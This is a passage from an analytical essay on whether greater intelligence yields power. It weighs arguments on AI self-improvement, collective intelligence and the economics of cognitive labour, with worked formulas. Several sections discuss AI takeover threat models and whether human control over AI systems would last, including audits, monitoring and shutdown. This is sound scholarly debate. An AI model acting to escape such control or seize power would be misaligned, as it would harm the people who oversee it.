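Chollet's fourth premise is that improvement in one place runs into limits elsewhere. He wrote that many things improve themselves in a loose sense. Better manufacturing robots make better robots, a larger empire has more soldiers to expand with, and money earns more money. None of these has grown explosively, because bottlenecks appear and other people resist.

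Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds. The neutrons in a nuclear weapon, for example, also form a feedback loop. He adds that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat and stop growing in 1200.

He roughly estimates that AI research would speed up by perhaps a factor of 50 if researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers and could do no new physics or biology experiments. If instead only the computers became a thousand times faster, he would expect a factor of at most 5.

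A standard formula shows what these guesses assume. If a fraction *x* of the work does not get any faster and the rest gets *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/*k*)

With *k* = 1,000, a fifty-fold speed-up requires *x* to be about 1.9%, so faster thinking would have to help with about 98% of the work. If *x* were 20%, the speed-up would be just under 5, and even infinitely fast thinking could not raise it above 5. Neither writer measured *x*. It is probably small for pure mathematics and large for drug trials, so the same machine could transform mathematics while hardly affecting drug trials.

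Chollet believed that history supported his view because scientific progress had been roughly linear. He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracies, and does not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He gives no evidence for that diagnosis, so Chollet's argument is stronger on this point. Yudkowsky does refute Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, by pointing out that the world economy has done so. But exponential growth can be slow. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

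Unlike Chollet, Barak thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because each advance helps produce the next. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He expected the acceleration to continue mainly through better tools, although he accepted that simulating a large, fast population of even average people would speed up discovery. He agreed with much of what Chollet said about tools but drew the opposite forecast from it. If human power comes from tools, a technology that makes better tools could increase that power very quickly.

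### Whether the argument also rules out human success

Yudkowsky repeatedly applies his chimpanzee test, checking whether an argument would also prove that humans cannot do much better than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but we would be wrong to infer that no human could reach the Moon. Chollet also wrote that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, but that difficulty should also have stopped human brains from outperforming those of other apes.

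This objection succeeds against Chollet's first, second and fourth premises if he means them as proof that no mind could greatly outperform ours. It is weaker against the third, because chimpanzees keep very little knowledge outside their brains, while an AI would start from the same store of knowledge as everyone else. To answer the third premise, Yudkowsky needs evidence that a better mind would add to that store much faster than people with computers already do, and a comparison with chimpanzees can't provide it.

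### A rounder ball or a taller tower

Chollet returned to the subject in a series of social media posts in March 2026, this time arguing that intelligence itself has an upper limit. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", which fits his earlier definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

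He granted that even clever people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, larger working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages through external tools.

Learning efficiency has a maximum, but that alone doesn't tell us how much room people have to improve. Suppose the best possible learner needs *n*\* examples to acquire a skill and another learner needs *n*. The second learner's efficiency is *n*\*/*n*, which cannot exceed 1. If people are at 0.8, a perfect learner would need only a fifth fewer examples than we do. If people are at 0.01, it would need a hundredth as many.

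A working device can be far below its physical limit, as early steam engines were. Physics limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work, but early eighteenth-century engines converted only about 1%, and engineers spent the next two centuries improving on them. The existence of an upper limit was no reason in 1720 to expect only small improvements.

Chollet therefore needs separate evidence that people are near the bound. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical reply to the posts, accepts that people are very good at learning from few examples. He cites the human score of about 85% on ARC, a puzzle test that Chollet designed to measure this ability, and notes that AI systems scored much lower. That lead has since disappeared on the first version of the test, where the ARC Prize Foundation gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, 97.5% in July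 2026. Neither score shows how close anyone is to the bound, because the scores count puzzles solved, not how few examples a perfect learner would have needed. Claude Opus 5 had also trained on far more material than any person could read.

Towell argues that people are near the upper limit of intelligence only for certain problems. Our ancestors had to keep track of a few companions, landmarks and steps in making a tool, so human minds are good at problems of that size. He bases this on the no free lunch theorem, which creates a problem for Chollet's view, because Chollet cited the same theorem in 2017 to argue that intelligence always relates to a specific kind of problem. If so, the limit does too, and a mind specialised in being human could be close to it in daily life but far from it in chemistry.

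Towell also thinks Chollet overestimates external tools. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but can hold only about seven in mind at once, so they may miss patterns that depend on many variables together. For example, if nine coins land at random and a hidden mechanism turns a tenth so that the number of heads is always even, anyone who looks at only nine of the ten coins will see random results.

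This example also shows what tools can do. A person who suspects such a rule can find it by writing down the results and counting. Even if the ten coins are mixed with 500 others, the person can normally identify them from a little over 500 throws using ordinary algebra, in simple steps that never require picturing all the coins together. The method works because somebody already knows what kind of rule to look for.

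Nobody had a method that worked as well for protein folding. The shape of a protein depends on how its many parts affect one another, and biologists with computers tried for decades to predict it accurately. Towell says DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded because it could consider all these interactions together. But people built AlphaFold and trained it on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. AlphaFold is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim about tools unless AI counts as one of our external tools, in which case the claim will be true whatever AI achieves.

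### People using AI as the standard of comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deliberately treat AI as a tool and argue that the important question about it concerns power, not intelligence. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have enormously more power because of better knowledge and tools. The limit on human ability is therefore the technology people have, rather than their biology. Since people can use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

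People did gain power through technology while their brains stayed the same, but this supports a narrower conclusion because it leaves open how much faster technology would have advanced with better brains. Similarly, if a farmer irrigates a field and gets a larger harvest from the same variety of wheat, the result shows that lack of water was a limit, but a better variety might still have increased the harvest further.

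Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give us the wrong intuitions. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, but attribute this to human slowness. They argue that success in most other work does not depend on fast reactions or long, fast calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system. They therefore expect AI to far outperform people at few real tasks, and not at political forecasting or persuasion.

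Speed explains much of what programs achieve in board games. AlphaGo Zero was much weaker when it could not search ahead. But extra time alone would probably not be enough for a human to win, because even a grandmaster with a week for every move would lack the judgement that a program acquires from millions of games. Speed also matters in work that doesn't require fast reactions, such as when a lawyer has a million pages to read.

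A more basic objection to this comparison is that a person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone by accepting whatever it suggests. A child who copies every move from a strong chess program will beat the world champion, but we would not say that the child has become good at chess. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in a chess team of one person and one AI, the person can hardly do better than defer to the AI. If other work became like this, people with AI would still match AI, but they would add nothing to its decisions.

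They would probably reply that people would add goals and authority, which is a good answer as far as power is concerned, because the child decides whether to play at all. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, so they would still have work if a machine took over motorway driving. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, a critical forum post, reports that Narayanan nonetheless expects AI to automate many of the tasks people now do, and growing parts of whole occupations.

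Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve every action, either most of the benefit of automation disappears or the person starts approving actions without checking them. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. They also say that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. But AI counts as part of the human team only while people control it, so part of the argument is circular. They need separate evidence that control would last, and their evidence from industrial safety comes from machines that did not make plans.

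Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they say that they do not know what comes after the world they describe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes how long that world would last. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and eventually to become so capable that present judgements about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this forecast, and it cannot refute them by itself, but their argument depends most on the assumption that it is wrong. If AI systems soon did nearly all the work of designing better ones, past experience with human tools would be a much poorer guide.

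### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose own definition of intelligence had committed him to ranking Stalin first, applied a similar argument to politics in a blog post of 16 May 2026, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He wrote that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about where power comes from because they reward strategic reasoning in isolation. He thinks real power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel also suspects that extreme power correlates even less with skill in abstract reasoning than with height.

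He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But he notes that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and he does not think this kind of progress is closely tied to power.

Intelligence can matter a lot even though other traits matter too. Almost no one with an IQ of 70 could become president, and an extra ten points might well help a president get more done. A weak correlation between intelligence and success among powerful people can hide this, because the least able candidates have already dropped out. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players earn the most, but only because nearly all of them are tall. Winning trust is also partly a mental skill, since it depends on understanding what other people want and fear.

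A commenter under the forum copy of Patel's essay adds that human societies have to combine different people's talents because a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics and a president may know nothing of physics. One AI system could understand both, and thousands of copies could pursue the same plan. This is a good reply to the idea that scientific and social ability will stay separate, but it does not explain why people would give the copies authority.

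Patel's evidence about groups suggests one reason why they might. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The national correlation doesn't prove that higher IQ makes countries richer, because good schools and good health can raise both test scores and wealth. Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and their work helped make it rich and powerful.

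Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. Customers, lenders and shareholders would give such firms authority for as long as the firms delivered better products or higher returns, so they would not need to seize it.

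## The case that AI extends problem-solving people already do in groups

Patel's automated firms would succeed as organisations, whether or not any single AI system in them was smarter than a person. Researchers who study how cultures develop explain human success similarly. They think groups have always done most of our problem-solving, and that an individual can achieve very little without what others have already worked out. If so, AI may matter mainly as a new way for groups to pool what they know.

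### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain, with people as its neurons. They argue that innovations come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and that people who can learn from many others have more chances of all three. They reject the common idea that a talented few produce innovations and pass them on to everyone else.

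Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, describe three factors that affect how fast a society innovates:

- Sociality is the size of the society and how well connected its members are.
- Transmission fidelity is how much of a skill or idea survives when one person learns it from another. Writing, schools and video all improve it.
- Cultural trait diversity is the variety of skills, beliefs and methods in the society, which supplies the material for new combinations.

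On this account, a society can keep improving its tools even though no member fully understands how they work, because people copy what succeeds. Muthukrishna applied this to individuals in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016): "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." He accepted that people differ in raw skill, but thought exposure to unfamiliar ideas explained the difference between Steve Jobs and an ordinary person. It is hard to show this from successful careers, because talented people also get invited to the places where new ideas circulate.

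The evidence about whole societies is better. According to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, early models predicted that larger and better connected groups would have more complex technology, and field data and experiments supported this. Later studies found that groups can also become too large or too tightly connected. Group size makes little difference to skills simple enough to work out alone.

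Individual ability still matters. *Not by transmission alone*, a paper from the same field, argues that most research on cultural evolution has concentrated on how ideas spread, and that how people invent them deserves more attention. In a very rough model, the number of new ideas is the number of people multiplied by the ideas each person has, so doubling either doubles the total. The collective-brain account explains why a lone genius achieves little, but a society of geniuses might still achieve far more than ours.

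### Language models as a way of pooling knowledge

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) apply this way of thinking to the large models behind chatbots and image generators in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They see these models as a technology that, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, lets people use information other people have gathered. They consider it a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making.

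Market prices illustrate their point. When a storm closes a port, a furniture maker a thousand miles away may not know about the storm, but she sees that timber costs more and uses less of it. The price leaves out almost everything about the storm and keeps the part she needs. A language model similarly compresses a huge amount of human writing into a form people can use, losing much of the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly gets help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the people AI companies pay to rate the chatbot's answers. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, wrote in a 2025 blog post that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

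This is a version of the scale view, but it allows for large effects. Farrell and colleagues say that improvements in printing played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and that it is too early to know whether large models will matter as much.

Their description fits a model that has only learned to predict human text. It fits less well once developers also reward the model for correct answers, because the model then learns from the results of its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did. AI agents now also write programs, run them and correct the errors, which libraries and markets don't do. Farrell and colleagues granted that an artificial system might one day investigate the world for itself, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. Farrell and Shalizi kept to this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), again calling it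 a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

They also point out that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. This matters for innovation because a researcher at the edge of a subject is by definition in a rare situation. If everyone consults the same few models, people may also end up with the same ideas, which would leave fewer different ideas to combine into new ones.

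### What limits groups

Larger groups have trouble with coordination, communication and conformity. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain part of this with a simple model in which *N* people have *M* fields of knowledge to learn, and each person has a limited capacity, *b*. Someone who studies one field reaches skill *b* in it, but someone who studies all *M* reaches only *b*/*M* in each.

If each person can hold 100 units of skill across ten fields, a specialist has all 100 in one field and a generalist has 10 in each. A group of specialists knows more than a group of generalists, but specialists in different fields may have no knowledge in common, which makes it hard for them to work together. In one simulation, the group's total knowledge rises as its population grows, while communication across the group becomes less efficient. A small town needs a doctor who knows some of everything,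 but New York is large enough to support one who treats only one part of the kidney.

Learning also takes longer as knowledge builds up. Most students never reach mathematics developed after 1900 unless they take a PhD, and scientists now make their major contributions later in life.

Conformity can be a problem even when everyone behaves sensibly. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which entrants could see which program was scoring best, and most of them copied it. Copying was a good strategy for each entrant, but over time the population converged on similar solutions. A better approach that started from a different design would have had few people working on it.

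Groups partly overcome these problems through institutions such as courts, firms and scientific journals. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that such institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". So we can infer little about a group's ability from its size unless we also know how it organises its work.

### Averaging judgements that share errors

There is a simple case in which we can calculate how much extra people help. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest. Each person's error is zero on average and has variance *s*², which is the average of the squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation *r*, so *r* is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The error of the group's average then has variance

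(1/*n*²) × [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

In the square brackets on the left, *ns*² comes from the individual errors, and *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² comes from the errors that pairs of people share. As the group grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same, so averaging over more people doesn't remove a mistake that they all make.

| Correlation between errors | 1 judge | 10 judges | 1,000 judges | Limit for any number |
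|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 37% | about 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 91% | about 90% | 90% |

The percentages show how much of one judge's error variance remains after averaging. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten people's judgments removes most of the variance that averaging can remove, and including another 990 people reduces it only slightly more. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by about 39% with ten people and about 45% with a thousand.

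Copies of one AI model have the same training and internal settings, so we should expect their errors to be much more alike than those of different people. The table's correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration. At that level, the copies' error has a higher floor, and ten copies are enough to get within one percentage point of it, whereas people with a correlation of 0.3 would need a group of 70 to get that close to theirs. A developer can lower the correlation by giving copies different information or by using models from different companies, though models that learned from much the same internet will still share some mistakes.

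The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Suppose one expert has an error variance of 1, nine novices each have a variance of 16, and all their errors are unrelated. A plain average of the ten estimates has a variance of (1 + 9 × 16)/100 = 1.45, so the expert would do better alone. But if the group knows how accurate each person is and weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the combined variance falls to 1/(1 + 9/16) = 0.64, which is better than the expert alone.

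### Kasparov versus the World

The 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World" shows a large group working out whom to trust. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part through a Microsoft website. Kasparov played White, and the World played Black, choosing the move with the most votes each turn. Each pair of moves had a two-day schedule: Kasparov took up to 12 hours, four young analysts had 12 hours to publish recommendations, the public had 18 hours to discuss and vote, and the organisers spent 6 hours checking the votes.

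In a similar event in 1996, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the voters. The World did much better in 1999, largely because of how its members organised themselves. On the tenth move Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst and the US women's champion, found a move that had not been played in any recorded game. She persuaded another analyst to support it, and it won 53% of the vote. Krush then maintained a shared tree of possible continuations, adding suggestions and refutations that people posted on the forum. This saved participants from repeating one another's work, and players much stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas.

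The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 18th, the other three analysts all preferred a different move, but hers won by 43% to 35%. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The game supports Yudkowsky's point that brains combine inefficiently, since 50,000 people were nowhere near 50,000 times as strong as one. But most of them were voting on analysis done by a much smaller group. The World also played far better than its typical member, who would have lost to Kasparov quickly.

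We cannot tell from one game how a group's strength grows with its size. Kasparov had the advantage of moving first and sometimes consulted two other players, and the World had chess programs. The contrast with Karpov's 1996 game suggests that a shared record and a trusted coordinator can matter more than another thousand voters, although Karpov's opponents may also have been weaker players.

### Dividing work instead of averaging it

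Members of a group that averages or votes all answer the same question, but a group can also divide its labour, as teams of human computers did, with members answering different questions and somebody combining the answers. Correlated errors do less harm when the work is divided this way. A thousand copies of a model can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one, even if they would all make exactly the same mistakes.

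Shared mistakes become a problem again when the copies check one another's work. Suppose 10% of the contract summaries contain an error. A reviewer who misses one error in ten leaves errors in 1% of the summaries. A copy of the model that wrote them may overlook the same kinds of errors, and if it misses eight in ten, 8% of the summaries will still contain an error.

Work also has to be divisible for extra workers to help much. One person can usually summarise one of 1,000 contracts without reading the rest, but the steps of a long proof depend on one another. If a job has 100 consecutive steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right only about 37% of the time unless somebody catches the errors. Adding workers to such a job does not help much unless they can find errors that the others miss.

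### Whether one system has to outdo a society

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues against fears of a sudden AI takeover by pointing to the importance of groups. Grace argues that a machine would have to match human society to dominate us, although the comparison between humans and other species suggests that being more intelligent than a person would be enough.

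She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His power comes from the discoveries of Alice and millions of others, and from systems such as banking and the internet that help people coordinate. Like Chollet, she adds that today's geniuses live much like everyone else. A system twice as smart as any person could afford a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but it would not get technology twice as good.

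Grace's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Even with von Neumann's help, about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb. She writes that if a society of that size sometimes produces a fantastic new weapon, anyone who expects the same of an entity slightly smarter than one person is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That factor mixes two kinds of work. Most of the hundred thousand built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a much smaller group designed the bombs. A very capable system would have had far fewer people to replace in the design work. Better thinking could have improved the plans for the plants, but people would still have had to build them.

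Grace's argument also concerns one system or a small number of them, and she accepts that AI systems could make great progress if, as a group, they outperformed a large human workforce. Such a group may not be far off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, has been growing about tenfold a year. Five more years at that rate would let developers run 100,000 systems for every one they run now, the same factor as Grace's. Ten years would let them run ten billion for every one, more than the number of people alive. The number could be much lower, because newer models may need more computing power and developers may use much of the supply for research.

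Grace makes two further points that adding more AI systems does not address. First, some of what people know is not in any text, because they learn it by working beside others or by using a factory that someone else designed. Second, AI systems might not have the rights and positions that let people use society's knowledge. Their owners would probably sell the systems' work and keep the income, so everyone could buy the results and the systems would gain little power. These points support her expectation of slower change, but they depend on how people choose to treat AI.

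### Societies of AI agents

James Evans, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on cultural technologies, has since put much more weight on AI agents. In the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next leap in intelligence will come from large societies of people and machines. They call the picture of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

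They argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the whole system did for the economy. The argument fits these cultures, but their earliest example supports it less well. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and the theory they cite for this links group size to brain size, so individual brains improved as well.

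They also report an experimental study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the essay, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B do better on hard problems because their written reasoning resembles a debate, with different points of view questioned and checked against one another. Evans and his colleagues tested this by prompting for more of this debate and strengthening it, and they conclude that it causes part of the improvement in accuracy. Models that developers reward only for correct answers also start to reason this way without being told to.

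This is good evidence that argument and checking help a model reason, but not that many models beat one, because a single network writes all the parts. A person does something similar when arguing both sides of a question before deciding. Yudkowsky remarked in 2017 that it matters little whether we describe a computing system as one agent or a hundred, provided it acts coherently towards a goal. If one network already counts as a society, a giant artificial mind could be one too, and the essay's contrast between them largely disappears.

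To find out whether several agents are better than one, researchers have to give the group and the single agent the same total computing power. Ten agents that each work for as long as a single agent use ten times as much computing, and may do better for that reason alone. The design of the group matters too. Evans and colleagues note that current reasoning models produce one conversation, like the transcript of a town meeting, while effective human groups have specialists, hierarchies and planned disagreement. They say researchers have applied almost none of a century's work on human teams to AI reasoning.

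One proposal is to create institutions for AI agents in which fixed roles matter more than who fills them, just as a court needs a judge, lawyers and a jury, whoever they are. This is a sensible way to build disagreement and checking into a group. But human jurors draw on different experiences when they weigh the same evidence. If copies of one model filled every role, the jury could easily accept the same mistakes as the judge.

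Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, criticised the essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups also produce "collective stupidity". Perhaps collective intelligence brought us to our present knowledge, but collective stupidity now cancels it out. AI agents that learned from that knowledge would then get stuck where we are. He cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size.

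Science could also be slowing down because the easier discoveries come first, in which case the slowdown would be little evidence of how well scientists think together. Holme does not claim to know which explanation is right. His more important objection to the analogy is that AI agents may stop resembling people as companies optimise them for profit. We could then learn little about their societies from what we know, good or bad, about human ones.

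### How machine groups could differ from human ones

Some limits on human groups are biological. Yudkowsky points out that no single brain can hold all of science, and that every newborn starts learning from nothing because nobody can copy knowledge into a child. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. If so, machines would compare more favourably with human groups than with individuals.

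In the model of specialists and generalists, a machine with a learning capacity of 1,000 units instead of 100 could know all ten fields as well as the human specialist knows one. Copies of it could divide up a project without losing their common knowledge. Evans and colleagues describe agents that create copies of themselves for parts of a task and later combine the results. A human manager dividing up the same work would have to recruit and train people, and couldn't be sure they had understood the job.

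Exact copying affects all three factors in the collective-brain account. It greatly improves transmission and makes it cheap to enlarge the group, but it reduces diversity, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think has the most potential for further human innovation. Farrell and colleagues suggest restoring some diversity by building groups from different models that debate one another. Machines may also need less diversity than people. AlphaGo Zero found new variations without any other player, because random choices gave it moves to try and the rules determined which ones won. A group of identical agents might explore mathematics in the same way. In medicine, where tests are slow, the initial choice of ideas matters more, and a thousand copies might all choose the same wrong ones.

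The collective-brain account may also not support the scale view in the long run. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the introduction to a collection of studies, discusses knowledge that a group has but none of its members do. No number of isolated families could have run a Sumerian grain store, because it needed written records and officials. If organisation can give a group abilities that its members lack, agents that can copy themselves and share what they learn might form organisations with abilities that no human organisation could have.

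## The case that AI mainly makes intellectual work cheaper and more plentiful

Economists tend to ask what a new technology makes cheaper and what people do differently as a result. These questions matter more from their point of view than whether a machine can out-think the best person or the best-organised group. Intelligence is one input to production, alongside materials, machines, land and time, and AI lowers its price. How much anyone gains depends on the supply of the other inputs and on how well extra thinking can substitute for them.

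### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the others stay fixed. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 single-seat planes and 60 pilots, another pilot is very useful, but once it has 100 pilots, another adds almost nothing until it buys another plane.

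Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", consisting of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He listed five things that would limit it:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
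- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

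Amodei treats physical laws as absolute limits but expects intelligence to get around many other limits over time. For example, better cell models might replace some animal experiments, and clever engineers might build the next particle accelerator sooner.

Amodei predicted that such a system would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He wrote that about one major discovery a year arguably drives more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also seem to have come late. His example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

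CRISPR is a weaker example than it seems. Biologists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but did not know their function, and researchers did not confirm by experiment that they help bacteria fight viruses until 2007. A more intelligent reader of the same papers might have guessed their function years earlier, but someone would still have had to do the experiments.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. The average rate is the same, but one year may be too short for experiments that have to be done in sequence. If a discovery needs four rounds of experiments and each takes a year, it will take at least four years however many geniuses work on it, though they could work on a thousand such discoveries at once.

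*Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei also expects some of them to be overcome, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon. He thinks self-improving AI will matter less than people imagine, because the other inputs will limit even a much smarter system.

### Why thinking cannot replace experiments

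Much of this argument appeared 16 years earlier in *Thinkism* (2008), a post by the writer Kevin Kelly on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quoted a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and within days has proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly thought very little would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He wrote that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

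Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that if an AI replaced experiments with simulations, people would still have to check the simulations against the real thing at its own speed, because a simulation runs faster only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body, for example, would run more slowly than the body.

But a model can leave out a lot and still be useful. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating the weather on Earth, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following each atom as the protein folds. AlphaFold did much of what the first step of the 2008 scenario required, but self-building machines did not follow within days. Kelly was therefore right about the later steps, though he underestimated how much a program could learn from data that laboratories had already collected. He accepts that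 AI will significantly speed up discovery, so he and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

### A formula for the value of extra thinking

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*aC*ᵐ + (1 − *a*)*N*ᵐ]¹ᐟᵐ, where *m* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

- *Y* is output.
- *C* is the cognitive input, meaning all the thinking that people and machines do.
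- *N* is everything else, such as laboratories, materials, vehicles and manual labour.
- *a* is the weight on the cognitive input, between 0 and 1.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other inputs, firms raise the ratio of *C* to *N* by about *σ*%.
- *m* is only a shorthand for the expression containing *σ*.

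Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, so *a* is 0.5, and we start with one unit of each, which gives one unit of output. At an elasticity of 0.5, *m* is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*N*)

With ten times the cognitive input, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. As *C* keeps growing, the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.5, which is only double the original output. At an elasticity of exactly 1, *m* is zero and the original formula no longer works, but its limit is *Y* = √(*C* × *N*). Ten times the cognitive input then multiplies output by √10, or 3.16, and output can keep growing without limit as *C* increases.

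| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 6.01 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | No ceiling |

Two people can agree about how capable AI will become and still expect very different results because they assume different elasticities. The difference between ten times and a thousand times as much thinking matters a great deal if the elasticity is 1, but hardly matters if it is 0.3.

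The formula also gives prices, if each input earns what its last unit adds to output. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in thinking lowers the price of a unit of thinking by about 97% and cuts the share of income that goes to cognitive work from a half to 9%. A unit of the other input becomes 3.3 times as valuable. Laboratory time would become much more expensive relative to chemists' work, so people would have a strong reason to build more laboratories.

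This is why robots matter so much to the result. A system that can only write reports leaves the other inputs, *N*, unchanged, but a system that runs robots, which build laboratories and more robots, increases them. If AI provides ten times the thinking and also helps to double the other inputs, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises 3.33-fold instead of 1.82-fold. If both inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold at any elasticity.

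The elasticity can differ between fields and over time. If a drug company suddenly had ten times as many chemists, most of them would be waiting for equipment a week later. But over ten years, the company could redesign its research to need fewer physical tests for each new drug.

### Weak links

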